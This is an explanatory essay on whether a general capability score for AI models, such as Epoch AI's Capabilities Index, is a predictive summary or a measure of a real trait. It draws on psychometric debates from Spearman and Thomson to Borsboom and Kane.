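# Instrumentalist and realist readings of a general AI capability factor

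## How one capability number is obtained from many benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise most of the differences between their scores. Instrumentalists hold that such a number is justified only by the predictions it makes possible. Realists reply that a number measures something only if a trait exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores, and that useful predictions do not show that these conditions hold.

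The disagreement between instrumentalists and realists matters most when nobody has run the relevant test. A developer may know how a new model scores on mathematics, programming and science questions without knowing whether it could help a novice culture a dangerous virus. The developer can justifiably infer more or less from the known scores depending partly on what the single capability number represents. Both sides accept the arithmetic behind that number, which comes from a much older argument about human intelligence.

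### Correlated tests and Spearman's general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each cell holds a score, usually the share of questions the model answered correctly. Any two columns have a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is near 1 if models that score high on one benchmark also score high on the other, near 0 if scores on one don't help predict scores on the other, and below 0 if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. When every pair of columns correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. This pattern is not logically necessary. If developers had been able to make models better at coding only by making them worse at history, the correlation between those two columns would be negative.

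The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in people in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared measures of children's school performance with simple sensory measures, such as a test of the smallest difference in pitch a child could hear. At one preparatory school, standing in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with standing in French and 0.66 with pitch discrimination. The lowest correlation in the table, between pitch discrimination and music, was 0.40.

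Spearman also noticed a pattern in the sizes of the correlations. With the subjects arranged from classics down to music, the correlations shrank fairly steadily along each row. This would happen if every test score depended partly on a common source, to a degree that varied by test, and partly on something specific to that test. He named the common source general intelligence, later *g*. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to such a factor. If the factor is all that two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Spearman thought *g* was something real in the mind and later speculated that it was a kind of mental energy. The correlations do not require that interpretation, and psychologists still argue over it.

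A general capability factor extends the idea from people to AI models. It is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistician introduces to account for observed scores. This one accounts for most of the variation that the benchmarks share. A model's general score is its value on this factor, or on an index that serves the same purpose.

### A weighted sum or a hypothesised source

Principal component analysis and factor analysis can each reduce a table of benchmark scores to one number per model. They often rank models similarly but rest on different assumptions. The correlations below are invented, and the last two columns show each method's results.

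| Benchmark | Maths | Coding | Science | Images | Loading on the common factor | Correlation with the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Images | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. After putting the four benchmarks on a common scale, the analyst chooses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the sum could grow without limit). Here the weights are 0.54, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.44, and the sum accounts for about 67% of the variation in the table. The calculation involves no hypothesis about where the scores come from. Given the scaling and weights, anyone can calculate the component's exact value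 for a model from its four scores.

Factor analysis instead assumes that one shared source, the common factor, contributes to each score in proportion to the benchmark's loading, and that the remainder is specific to that benchmark. The image benchmark has a loading of 0.60, so the factor accounts for 0.60 squared, or 36%, of the variation in its scores. The other 64% comes from specific skill and measurement error. Across the four benchmarks, the factor accounts for about 58% of the variation. The component accounts for more because its weighted sum also includes some of what is specific to each benchmark. However, the factor reproduces every correlation between benchmarks in the table. An analyst can only estimate a given model's position on the factor, because four observed scores cannot determine both the factor and four unknown remainders.

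The two procedures also differ in that a single factor can fail to fit the scores, while a first component can always be computed. Even four unrelated benchmarks would yield a first component, which would hold about a quarter of the variation. A single factor fits only if the correlations obey certain equalities. In the invented table, maths–coding times science–images (0.72 × 0.42) equals maths–science times coding–images (0.63 × 0.48). If the correlation between coding and images were 0.70 instead of 0.48 and the others stayed the same, no single factor would fit. Passing this check shows that one factor is enough to describe the table, but not that one cause produced it.

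An instrumentalist can accept the principal component if it forecasts well, but a realist needs at least a common factor, because a sum computed from the scores cannot have caused them.

### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Real tables of AI results are harder to handle than this one because many scores are missing and some benchmarks have ceilings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but uses only 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the cells. Ceilings can hide large differences between models, since two strong models may both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, even though one is far better at hard tasks.

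Their solution, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research organisation Epoch AI, borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It has one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The curve is flat near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it.

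If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a model's capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty, then α(C − D) is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The model should score σ(1), which is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. On a benchmark one unit harder with the same slope, C − D is −0.5 and the same model should score about 27%. On either benchmark, a model two units above the difficulty should score about 98%, and further gains in capability barely raise the score.

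The slope is roughly equivalent to a loading because it sets how closely scores on the benchmark follow C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

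Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from the recorded scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a program to adjust all of them together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the recorded ones, with a small penalty on large values. Models that took different sets of tests can be placed on one scale if those sets overlap. For example, if one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B link both models and all three tests.

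Epoch AI has since replaced this fit with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. A score of exactly 100% would be consistent with an indefinitely high capability, and the distribution in the new fit does not allow such a score, so Epoch AI now trims perfect results to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results are sensitive to how this trimming is done.

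Other decisions come before the fit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the organisation rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns 40% on a four-option test into 20%. It also keeps each model's best result across settings, such as how long the model may reason, and drops models with fewer than four scores. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight.

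### Why the zero point and the unit are conventions

Adding 3 to the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and so every predicted score. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 20 and dividing all slopes by 20 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. In the worked case, the gap of 0.5 becomes 10 and the slope of 2 becomes 0.1, so their product is still 1 and the expected score is still 73%. All these versions of the scale fit any benchmark results equally well, so the maker of the scale has to pick one.

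Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For its public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 68% of GPT-5's on the first scale and 87% on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary.

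Differences between scores are more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the best score to date has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 20 points between the two anchor models amount to about 17 months of progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

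That claim depends on the particular shape chosen for the S-curve, and other measures space the same models differently. One such measure is the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the ECI means exponential growth in hours. The forum essay *General capability* argues that the two charts show the same trend on different vertical axes and that neither measures capability.

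### What the index now covers

The index uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's list. The benchmarks range from school arithmetic to research mathematics and include chess puzzles and computer use. They also include Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so the general score already reflects some dangerous abilities to a small degree.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models in its title as the top two on the index, so the frontier is at 174 or slightly higher. Hong tried both on Epoch AI's own work and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee, so a record score does not establish which jobs a model can do.

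A single number also hides how a model's ability varies between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead in software engineering. Later data and the new fit have since raised GPT-6 Astra's overall score to 169.

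Ho and colleagues, who built the scale, write that the assumption of a single capability number is "of course not the case." They adopted it for simplicity, to see whether it would give informative results. In its plain-language summary, Epoch AI calls the assumption over-simplified. Yet Epoch AI also likens the index to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture a broad underlying capability, which is closer to how Spearman spoke of *g*.

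The equation is compatible with both the instrumentalist and the realist reading. Given enough overlapping scores, the program will return a value of C for every model, whether or not anything inside the models corresponds to it. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether an evaluator can use a model's C to predict its results on tests that were not used in the fit. The second is whether C measures a trait within the models that varies between them and causes their benchmark scores to differ.

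## The instrumentalist and realist positions and the arguments for each

Instrumentalists think an evaluator needs to know only whether C predicts results outside the fit. Their case has five steps:

1. Anyone who forecasts AI progress needs a quantity that allows comparison between models from different years.
2. No single benchmark provides one for long, because models soon reach its ceiling.
3. A general score fitted to many overlapping benchmarks does provide one.
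4. If the score gives accurate predictions, those predictions justify its use.
5. People who use the score therefore need to make no further claim about what exists inside the models.

Both sides can agree that forecasters need a long-lived scale. Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Very hard benchmarks, meanwhile, cannot distinguish between weak models. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor, for example, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Realists object mainly to the last step of the instrumentalist argument, that if a score predicts accurately, nobody needs to say what it measures.

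Ho and colleagues, who built the scale, are the clearest example of the instrumentalist attitude in AI. They concede that no single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, and they adopted one mainly for simplicity. They became more confident that the approach is useful when they found that its results broadly agreed with experts' assessments of the models and with earlier estimates of how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a given performance. This agreement is weaker support than a successful forecast, because the expert opinions and earlier estimates already existed when they built the scale.

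The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known general defence of the instrumentalist position in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He held that economists should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts the phenomena it covers, and that false assumptions do not count against it. For example, a botanist might predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks the most sunlight, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves do not deliberate, but this assumption correctly predicts denser foliage on the sunny side. Similarly, a forecaster can treat AI models as if each had a single amount of capability.

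Friedman held that a formula's user has to know where it works, a condition his followers sometimes drop. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. People have had centuries to learn where that formula works, but forecasters have only a few years of experience with general scores, and the models have changed a good deal in that time.

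### Why an estimate needs something to estimate

The realist case comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), start from the fact that a latent variable is both an unknown in an equation, like C in the equation behind the ECI, and a number calculated from observed scores, like the 169 that Epoch AI publishes for GPT-6 Astra. People usually call the published number an estimate of the unknown, which raises the question of what real thing it estimates.

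Suppose the index places one model two points above another. The statistics behind the fit can be used to calculate the probability that this order is wrong, but the order can be wrong only if there is a correct order. If "capability" were just a name for whatever the program returns, the only possible error in a model's score would be an arithmetic one. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that anyone who estimates a latent variable and worries about error in the estimate is already treating the variable as having a true value.

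They think Bayesian methods make this commitment plainer. A Bayesian analyst first spreads probability over the values a quantity might have, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The analyst is therefore certain that the quantity has some value. Epoch AI's current fit is Bayesian, so the argument applies to it directly.

An instrumentalist could respond with operationalism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it. Borsboom and colleagues reply that each set of questions would then define its own latent variable. An index fitted to 38 benchmarks would measure something different from one fitted to 59, and it would make no sense to place models given different tests on one scale. Forecasters wanted a general score because they needed such a scale, so operationalism undermines the instrumentalist case for using one.

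A more careful instrumentalist can explain how the number could be wrong without referring to a trait. The range around GPT-6 Astra's 169 could describe how far the number would move if the model took many more benchmarks of the same kind. That is a claim about future scores, and it can be true or false. Borsboom and colleagues say they have shown that realism is the natural interpretation of estimation but have not ruled out every other, and they leave it to their opponents to work out an alternative. The difficulty with this one is deciding what counts as "the same kind". More mathematics and coding tests plainly do, but it is much less clear that a laboratory exercise with viruses does.

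Borsboom and colleagues also ask why an instrumentalist would take the score's weights from a theory about an unobserved source. If the score is only a device for compressing data, no set of weights is better justified than any other. The instrumentalist can answer that the best weights are those that predict best, but different forecasts call for different weights. A score designed to predict results on hacking exercises would probably give more weight to coding benchmarks, and one designed to predict chart reading would give more to image benchmarks. Ho and colleagues similarly acknowledge that where a benchmark depends heavily on particular skills, a forecaster may do better to extrapolate that benchmark's own record. So accurate prediction does not by itself justify a *general* score. A general score also has to match or beat scores designed for the specific forecast, and it is most likely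 to do so where data on the forecast's target are scarce.

### Whether capability produces the scores or summarises them

Realists also care about the direction of causation. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, a personality trait that makes people more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the construct is a summary of the scores, as when social scientists combine income, education and neighbourhood into socioeconomic status. A pay rise increases a person's socioeconomic status but is not caused by that increase.

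The difference affects how to interpret a change in an AI model's results. Suppose a developer trains a model on the hacking exercises in Cybench, and its Cybench score rises while every other score stays the same. The general score will probably rise a little. On a formative interpretation, the model's capability has increased slightly, because capability is defined as a combination of the scores. On a reflective interpretation, the model has gained a specific skill but its general capability has not changed, so the rise in the general score is an error.

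The principal components of the previous section are formative. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, points out that the scores "cause" a component only in the sense that the items on a bill cause the total. He describes how personality researchers forgot this. They repeatedly found five components in principal component analyses of questionnaires, and described them as biologically based tendencies that influence behaviour. Some of them then tested a model in which five common factors produce the answers, and it fitted badly. They blamed the method of testing, although the component analyses had never tested the causal claim.

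Switching to factor analysis does not solve the whole problem. In a published reply to Borsboom, the statistician Willem Heiser doubts that latent traits would have protected the personality researchers from wishful thinking. He suggests that diagrams full of arrows may have given psychologists false hope of discovering causes in correlations without controlled experiments. His doubt is reasonable, because a factor model only states a causal hypothesis in a form that data could contradict, though this is still more than a component analysis does.

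The equation behind the ECI makes each expected score depend on C, which gives it the reflective form. But Ho and colleagues defend it by its usefulness, which is how one would defend a formative summary. Borsboom and colleagues consider this combination inconsistent, though they leave open whether researchers should tolerate the inconsistency. Unlike a simple sum, the reflective equation can handle models that took different tests. An instrumentalist can reasonably keep it for that reason, provided nobody cites its form as evidence of a trait.

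Formative models can also be tested empirically. Borsboom and colleagues note that researchers can check whether socioeconomic status acts as a single variable in predicting health. If, among people with the same status, those who are richer but less educated are reliably healthier, the status score omits information that matters. A forecaster can similarly test whether individual benchmark results improve a prediction about AI models once the general score is known. If they do, the general score is an inadequate summary for that prediction.

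### From differences between models to the workings of one model

Differences in a single trait could cause differences in scores across a population without the trait being part of the process that produces any one member's answers. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Albert Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, holds the numbers in working memory, recalls the idea of addition and tries out several rules. Then he sees that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. A full account of how he reached his answer would mention perception, memory and insight, but it would not include general intelligence as a further cause at any step.

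The factor supports a claim about differences between people. If the testers had drawn a less intelligent person from the population, they would probably have recorded a lower score. This does not establish that reducing Einstein's own intelligence would make him answer as that person does. The equivalent inference holds for height, because platform shoes help a short man reach a shelf just as being taller would. Nobody has shown that it holds for intelligence. Two equally intelligent people may miss the same question for different reasons, one because he forgets patterns and the other because he cannot picture rotated shapes.

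Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which people differed in structure. One factor governed the changes in one person's scores over time, two factors governed those in another's, and so on. When the researchers compared all the simulated people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even where most individuals had some other structure. A good fit across a population therefore does not show that the same model holds for any given member, or even for most of them.

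Likewise, a factor fitted to scores from many AI models describes how those models differ. In the invented table of the previous section, the common factor accounts for 58% of the variation across the four benchmarks, but this does not mean that general capability produced 58% of any one model's results. Two models with the same general score could fail the same hacking exercise for different reasons. One might lack knowledge of the relevant software flaw, while the other has that knowledge but loses track of its plan halfway through. Giving the second model a place to keep notes might allow it to succeed, but would not help the first. An evaluator cannot tell from the general score which case applies.

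AI models are easier than people to test repeatedly. Some psychometric theory rests on a thought experiment in which a person answers the same question many times and is brainwashed between attempts to forget the earlier ones. Borsboom and colleagues say that this makes it impossible to test whether a measurement model holds for each individual. A language model that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts, so an evaluator can ask it the same question a thousand times and count the correct answers.

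Evaluators can also vary one model's reasoning time or compare versions from different stages of its training. If its scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together in the same pattern seen across models, that would be evidence for what Borsboom and colleagues call a locally homogeneous construct, meaning a dimension that is the same within individuals as between them. If different models show different patterns, the construct is locally heterogeneous, and the general factor describes the population but not how individual models are organised. Realists can therefore investigate in AI the question raised by the argument about Einstein, which has mostly served as a warning in psychology.

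### What a good fit does not prove

A researcher can be a realist about a method and still doubt that the trait exists. Borsboom and colleagues say that a researcher who fits a factor model to intelligence tests need not believe in general intelligence. They mention a demonstration in which a researcher recorded people's coin tosses as right and wrong answers. The results fit a standard model of ability perfectly, although nobody thinks people differ in their ability to toss heads.

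A good fit does not establish the form of a trait either. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a statistical model with continuous factors and one with distinct types can imply exactly the same correlations. For example, suppose the AI models in the invented benchmark table fall into two equal groups, one strong and one weak. The average gap between the groups is 1.8 standard deviations in maths, 1.6 in coding, 1.4 in science and 1.2 in images, and scores within each group are unrelated. The correlation between two benchmarks is then a quarter of the product of their gaps. For maths and coding this is 0.25 × 1.8 × 1.6, or 0.72, which matches the table, as do the other five correlations. The same correlations could therefore come from AI models that differ by degree along one scale or from AI models of two kinds. Other arrangements, including ones with several causes, can also produce a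 general factor.

According to Borsboom and colleagues, the method requires the researcher to proceed *as if* the trait existed. They compare this to treating a sample as random when hardly any sample is. *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* (2013), by the philosopher S. Brian Hood, similarly separates the realism built into psychometric practice from a settled belief in particular traits. On this view, Epoch AI can search for the true value of C, report its uncertainty and choose between statistical models without asserting that general capability exists. This brings the two positions closer together. It also means that realists cannot treat the use of a latent variable model as an admission that the trait is real.

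The psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew a distinction that helps clarify what an instrumentalist can consistently claim. *On a Distinction between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (1948) separates intervening variables, which summarise observed relations, from hypothetical constructs, which refer to an unobserved entity or process. An intervening variable has no content beyond the observations and the rule for combining them, so it is legitimate as long as the rule is clear. A hypothetical construct has additional content, so claims about it can be false even when the summary of the observations is accurate.

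MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that psychologists often introduced a term as a summary and later used it as the name of a hidden cause. People can easily do the same with a general score. They might first say that a model scored 169 on the index, then that it is more capable than a model that scored 160, and finally that it will probably do better at tasks nobody has tried. The last claim goes beyond the scores. An instrumentalist can still make it if general scores have predicted results on similar tasks before, but can't support it by appealing to the model's underlying capability. Epoch AI's comparison of the index to an IQ test makes it easier to treat the summary as a cause, because most people take an IQ score to describe something about the person.

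### Prediction in new conditions

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Friedman in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). He imagines a used-car buyer who reasons that a good car is one that drives well, so a road test is the only relevant test and there is no point in looking at the engine. This would be sound if the buyer could observe every journey the car will ever make. But a road test covers only a few miles, and the buyer may be able to tell from a worn part how the car will behave on a mountain road next winter. In Hausman's view, Friedman made the same mistake. Even if a good theory is one that predicts well, it does not follow that checking predictions is the only useful way to examine it. The truth of a theory's assumptions is evidence about whether it will keep working in new circumstances.

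The forecasts of Ho and colleagues partly support this reply. They extrapolated the trend in the best models' scores to October 2028, and they acknowledge that the method ignores what drives the trend. Progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems help with AI research. They also tested how the method would have done in September 2024, just before developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A forecaster who understood how the new training worked might have expected the acceleration, as Hausman would predict. But the error was smaller than a realist might have feared, even though Ho and colleagues chose that starting date because it was about the worst possible for the method.

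Instrumentalists can accept much of Hausman's argument. They can agree to examine the mechanisms inside models whenever this improves their forecasts, and treat what they learn as another predictive tool. But they then give up the claim that users of a general score never need to say anything about what exists inside the models. Users could leave that question aside only where new models and tasks are similar enough to the old ones.

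A test can also predict performance consistently across groups and still be a biased measure of ability. Borsboom highlights a 1997 result by the psychologist Roger Millsap on this point. Many psychologists had assumed that if the same formula predicts later performance from test scores in two groups, the test must measure ability equally well in both. Millsap showed that, under realistic conditions, identical prediction is generally a sign of biased measurement when the groups differ in average ability.

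A small example explains this result. Suppose a test score is ability plus random error, and ability and error have equal variance within each group. Average ability is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and the test treats the groups alike. A score of 1 is above average in group A and probably reflects some luck, so the best estimate of ability and later performance for people in that group with this score is 0.5. In group B the same score is exactly average, so the best estimate is 1. Predicting performance from this unbiased test therefore requires a different formula for each group. An examiner could make one formula work for both by adding a point to every score in group B, but the test would then overstate that group's ability.

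The two groups might be models from two developers. If a single equation predicts some later result from the general score equally well for both, an instrumentalist has all the forecast requires. A realist still cannot infer that the score measures the same trait to the same degree in both sets of models. How much this matters depends on the amount of error. In the example, cutting the error variance to a twentieth of the variance in ability shrinks the gap between the two predictions from 0.5 to about 0.05. The psychologist Lee Anna Clark wrote in another reply to Borsboom that Millsap's point makes no practical difference in real settings. Borsboom answered that the burden of showing that the discrepancy is negligible falls on people who cite equal prediction as proof of an unbiased test. That seems right for AI as well, where "error" would include everything specific to the benchmarks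 that developers happen to have run.

### Networks of laws

Several writers have looked for a middle position, on which a construct must do more than predict but need not be a real trait. The most influential attempt is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To test whether an instrument measures the construct, researchers check whether its scores fit the network. If they do not, either the instrument or the network needs to change.

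A sketch of such a network for general capability already exists. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability appears to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The general score is also related to METR's time horizon and should correlate positively with every benchmark in the index. Each relation could turn out to be false, so the network is a stronger claim than a bare summary, but it doesn't include the claim that general capability is a thing inside a model.

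Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this approach suits language models better than the alternatives. He considers it too demanding to require, as strict realists do, that a capability exist and cause the scores, since it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research on models' internal workings has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, and he thinks it would have to do much more to support realism about reasoning. He also rejects the view that people should therefore stop attributing capabilities to language models, because doing so helps describe, predict and evaluate what the models do.

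Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they build benchmarks. At present they often build a benchmark first, call it a test of reasoning and interpret a high score as reasoning ability. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a series or completing a syllogism. They would check that its questions represent the task, that its scores agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task, and that they predict the outcomes that matter to users.

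Next they would combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities. The theory of human abilities implies that reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If a language model does very well on reasoning but very badly on working memory, as some studies suggest, the data conflict with the theory. Freiesleben admits that no rule determines which to revise. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but he accepts that abilities may be organised differently in language models than in people.

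This is better than choosing whatever benchmarks are available and naming the result, but it helps less with the general factor than with specific abilities. Much of the method's discriminating power comes from pairs of abilities that should be unrelated, and a table with a positive manifold has no such pairs. General capability also has few distinctive relations of its own, since its main role in the network is to connect to everything.

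Freiesleben reports a deeper objection from later work by Borsboom and colleagues, who would say that correlations of any size are not enough. He replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If none exists, agreement still partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology for language models. The reply is fair, but it shows that a researcher can complete the whole procedure without learning whether a causal structure exists.

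That gap matters when someone intervenes. A developer might, for example, remove all virology from a model's training data and find that the model still gets a high general score. If one general trait produces competence across subjects, the model might work out much of the missing material. If the general score rises because developers usually train models on every subject at once, the model should be much worse at virology. Both accounts fit the same correlations among ordinary models, so a network that contains only those correlations implies nothing about the altered model. Adding a law that covers the altered model means taking a position on what causes what, so in such cases Cronbach and Meehl's approach postpones the dispute.

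### A separate argument for each inference

The measurement theorist Michael Kane starts from what people want to do with a score. His reply to Borsboom, *In Praise of Pluralism* (2006), proposes that test users state every inference they intend to draw and support each with suitable evidence. A claim about how someone did on a particular test needs little support. A prediction about performance outside the test needs a record of such predictions, and a claim that a latent trait caused the performance needs experiments and theory.

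Kane accepts defining a variable by the procedure that measures it, as long as the definition doesn't bring in unacknowledged theoretical claims. He doesn't think a sophisticated statistical model changes the status of the resulting scale. Without a substantive theory, a scale gets its meaning largely from the tasks used to build it. Saying that some unspecified trait caused the scores does little harm if the speaker infers nothing else from it. But anyone who uses that supposed trait to justify a prediction about new tasks needs separate evidence for the prediction.

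Kane also thinks that realists demand an explanation too early, because an account of how an attribute produces test results comes near the end of a research programme. For a long time scientists defined the metre by a metal bar in Paris, and that definition was good enough for most purposes before a deeper theory of length became available. Borsboom agreed with much of this but doubted that psychologists were on their way to such an account. He thought too many of them had settled for rules of thumb about correlations and stopped asking how their tests worked. The same could happen with general scores in AI, since users of an index that keeps producing plausible rankings have little reason to investigate what produces them.

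Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach gives little guidance on what a construct such as reasoning is. He adds that Kane himself expects inferences about theoretical constructs to rest on a network of laws. He also says that some writers, including Hood, see the causal, network and inference-based approaches as complementary. A researcher could use Kane's method to list the claims, a network of laws to define the constructs, and causal evidence wherever a claim depends on causes.

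Combining them in this way avoids the dispute for some purposes. An analyst forecasting next year's scores on a new set of mathematics problems can cite the record of similar forecasts without saying what general capability is. To support an untested claim that a high-scoring model could help a novice culture a virus, the analyst needs either a good record of predicting that kind of ability in similar models or a reason to think that whatever raises the general score also produces the dangerous skill. The first is an instrumentalist argument, and it weakens as the new model departs from the earlier ones. The second depends on the causal claim that realists have been asking for.

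## How several different causes can produce the same general factor

Correlations between benchmarks cannot establish that causal claim, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.6. A single trait would explain this if every test had a loading of about 0.775 on it, because the product of any two loadings would then be about 0.6.

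The first principal component of this table gives all ten tests equal weight. If each score has a variance of 1, the total variance is 10 and the component's variance is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, or 64% of the total. This share depends only on the correlations, so any other cause that makes ten tests correlate at 0.6 will produce the same component. Psychologists have worked out several such causes for human intelligence, and the way companies develop AI adds more.

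### Tests that sample many small elements

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson first made his case against Spearman with dice. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) built ten tests from 145 dice, scoring each test as the total of its dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so the tests had no general factor. Thomson and his students threw the full set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. He then applied Spearman's own check, in which a value near 1 indicated a general factor, and got an average of 1.04.

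Thomson called the existence of general ability an open question that calculations like Spearman's could not answer. His example had a weakness, though, because he had decided in advance which tests shared which dice.

Thomson (1951) instead let the overlap between tests arise by chance in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*. He supposed that a mind can form a very large number of "bonds" and that each test draws on a random sample of them. A bond, for him, was just some very simple part of what causes a performance, whether inherited or learned.

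Suppose there are 1,000 such elements, which vary independently from one person (or AI model) to another. Each test draws on 600 of them at random, and the score is their sum. Any element in one test has a 60% chance of being in another, so two tests share about 360. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 600, and the shared elements give the two tests a covariance of about 360. Their correlation is therefore about 360/600, or 0.6. The first principal component of ten such tests accounts for about 64% of the variation, just as it would if a single trait produced the same correlations. Yet only about six of the 1,000 elements are likely to be in all ten tests. With 20 tests there would probably be none, and the correlations would still be about 0.6.

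Tests can draw on different shares of the elements. The correlation between any two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For example, the correlations in the invented benchmark table in the first section result if maths draws on 81% of the elements, coding on 64%, science on 49% and images on 36%. The correlation between maths and coding is then the square root of 0.81 × 0.64, which is 0.72.

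A single factor requires certain products of correlations to be equal, and random sampling also accounts for these equalities. Thomson calculated that chance would typically make the two products in an equality differ by about 0.20 in a mind with only six bonds, and by about 0.13 in one with 12. The variance of the difference is roughly inversely proportional to the number of bonds, so with 1,000 bonds the products would typically differ by about 0.01, too little to notice in most data.

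Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, replies for the realist that the tests can correlate only if each bond is able to contribute to any of them, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. On this view, Thomson cut *g* into "a gaggle of little gs" rather than explaining it away. The arithmetic partly supports Tredoux. If an analyst adds up all 1,000 elements for each person, every test correlates with that total at 600/√(600 × 1,000), or 0.775, the same loading that the single trait needed. Among people with the same total, the tests no longer correlate, so the total does everything statistically that the trait would do.

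However, the total is a sum, so it is a formative summary. Raising it requires raising particular elements, and each element helps only on the tests that draw on it. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary fit a modern version of Thomson's model to data and conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

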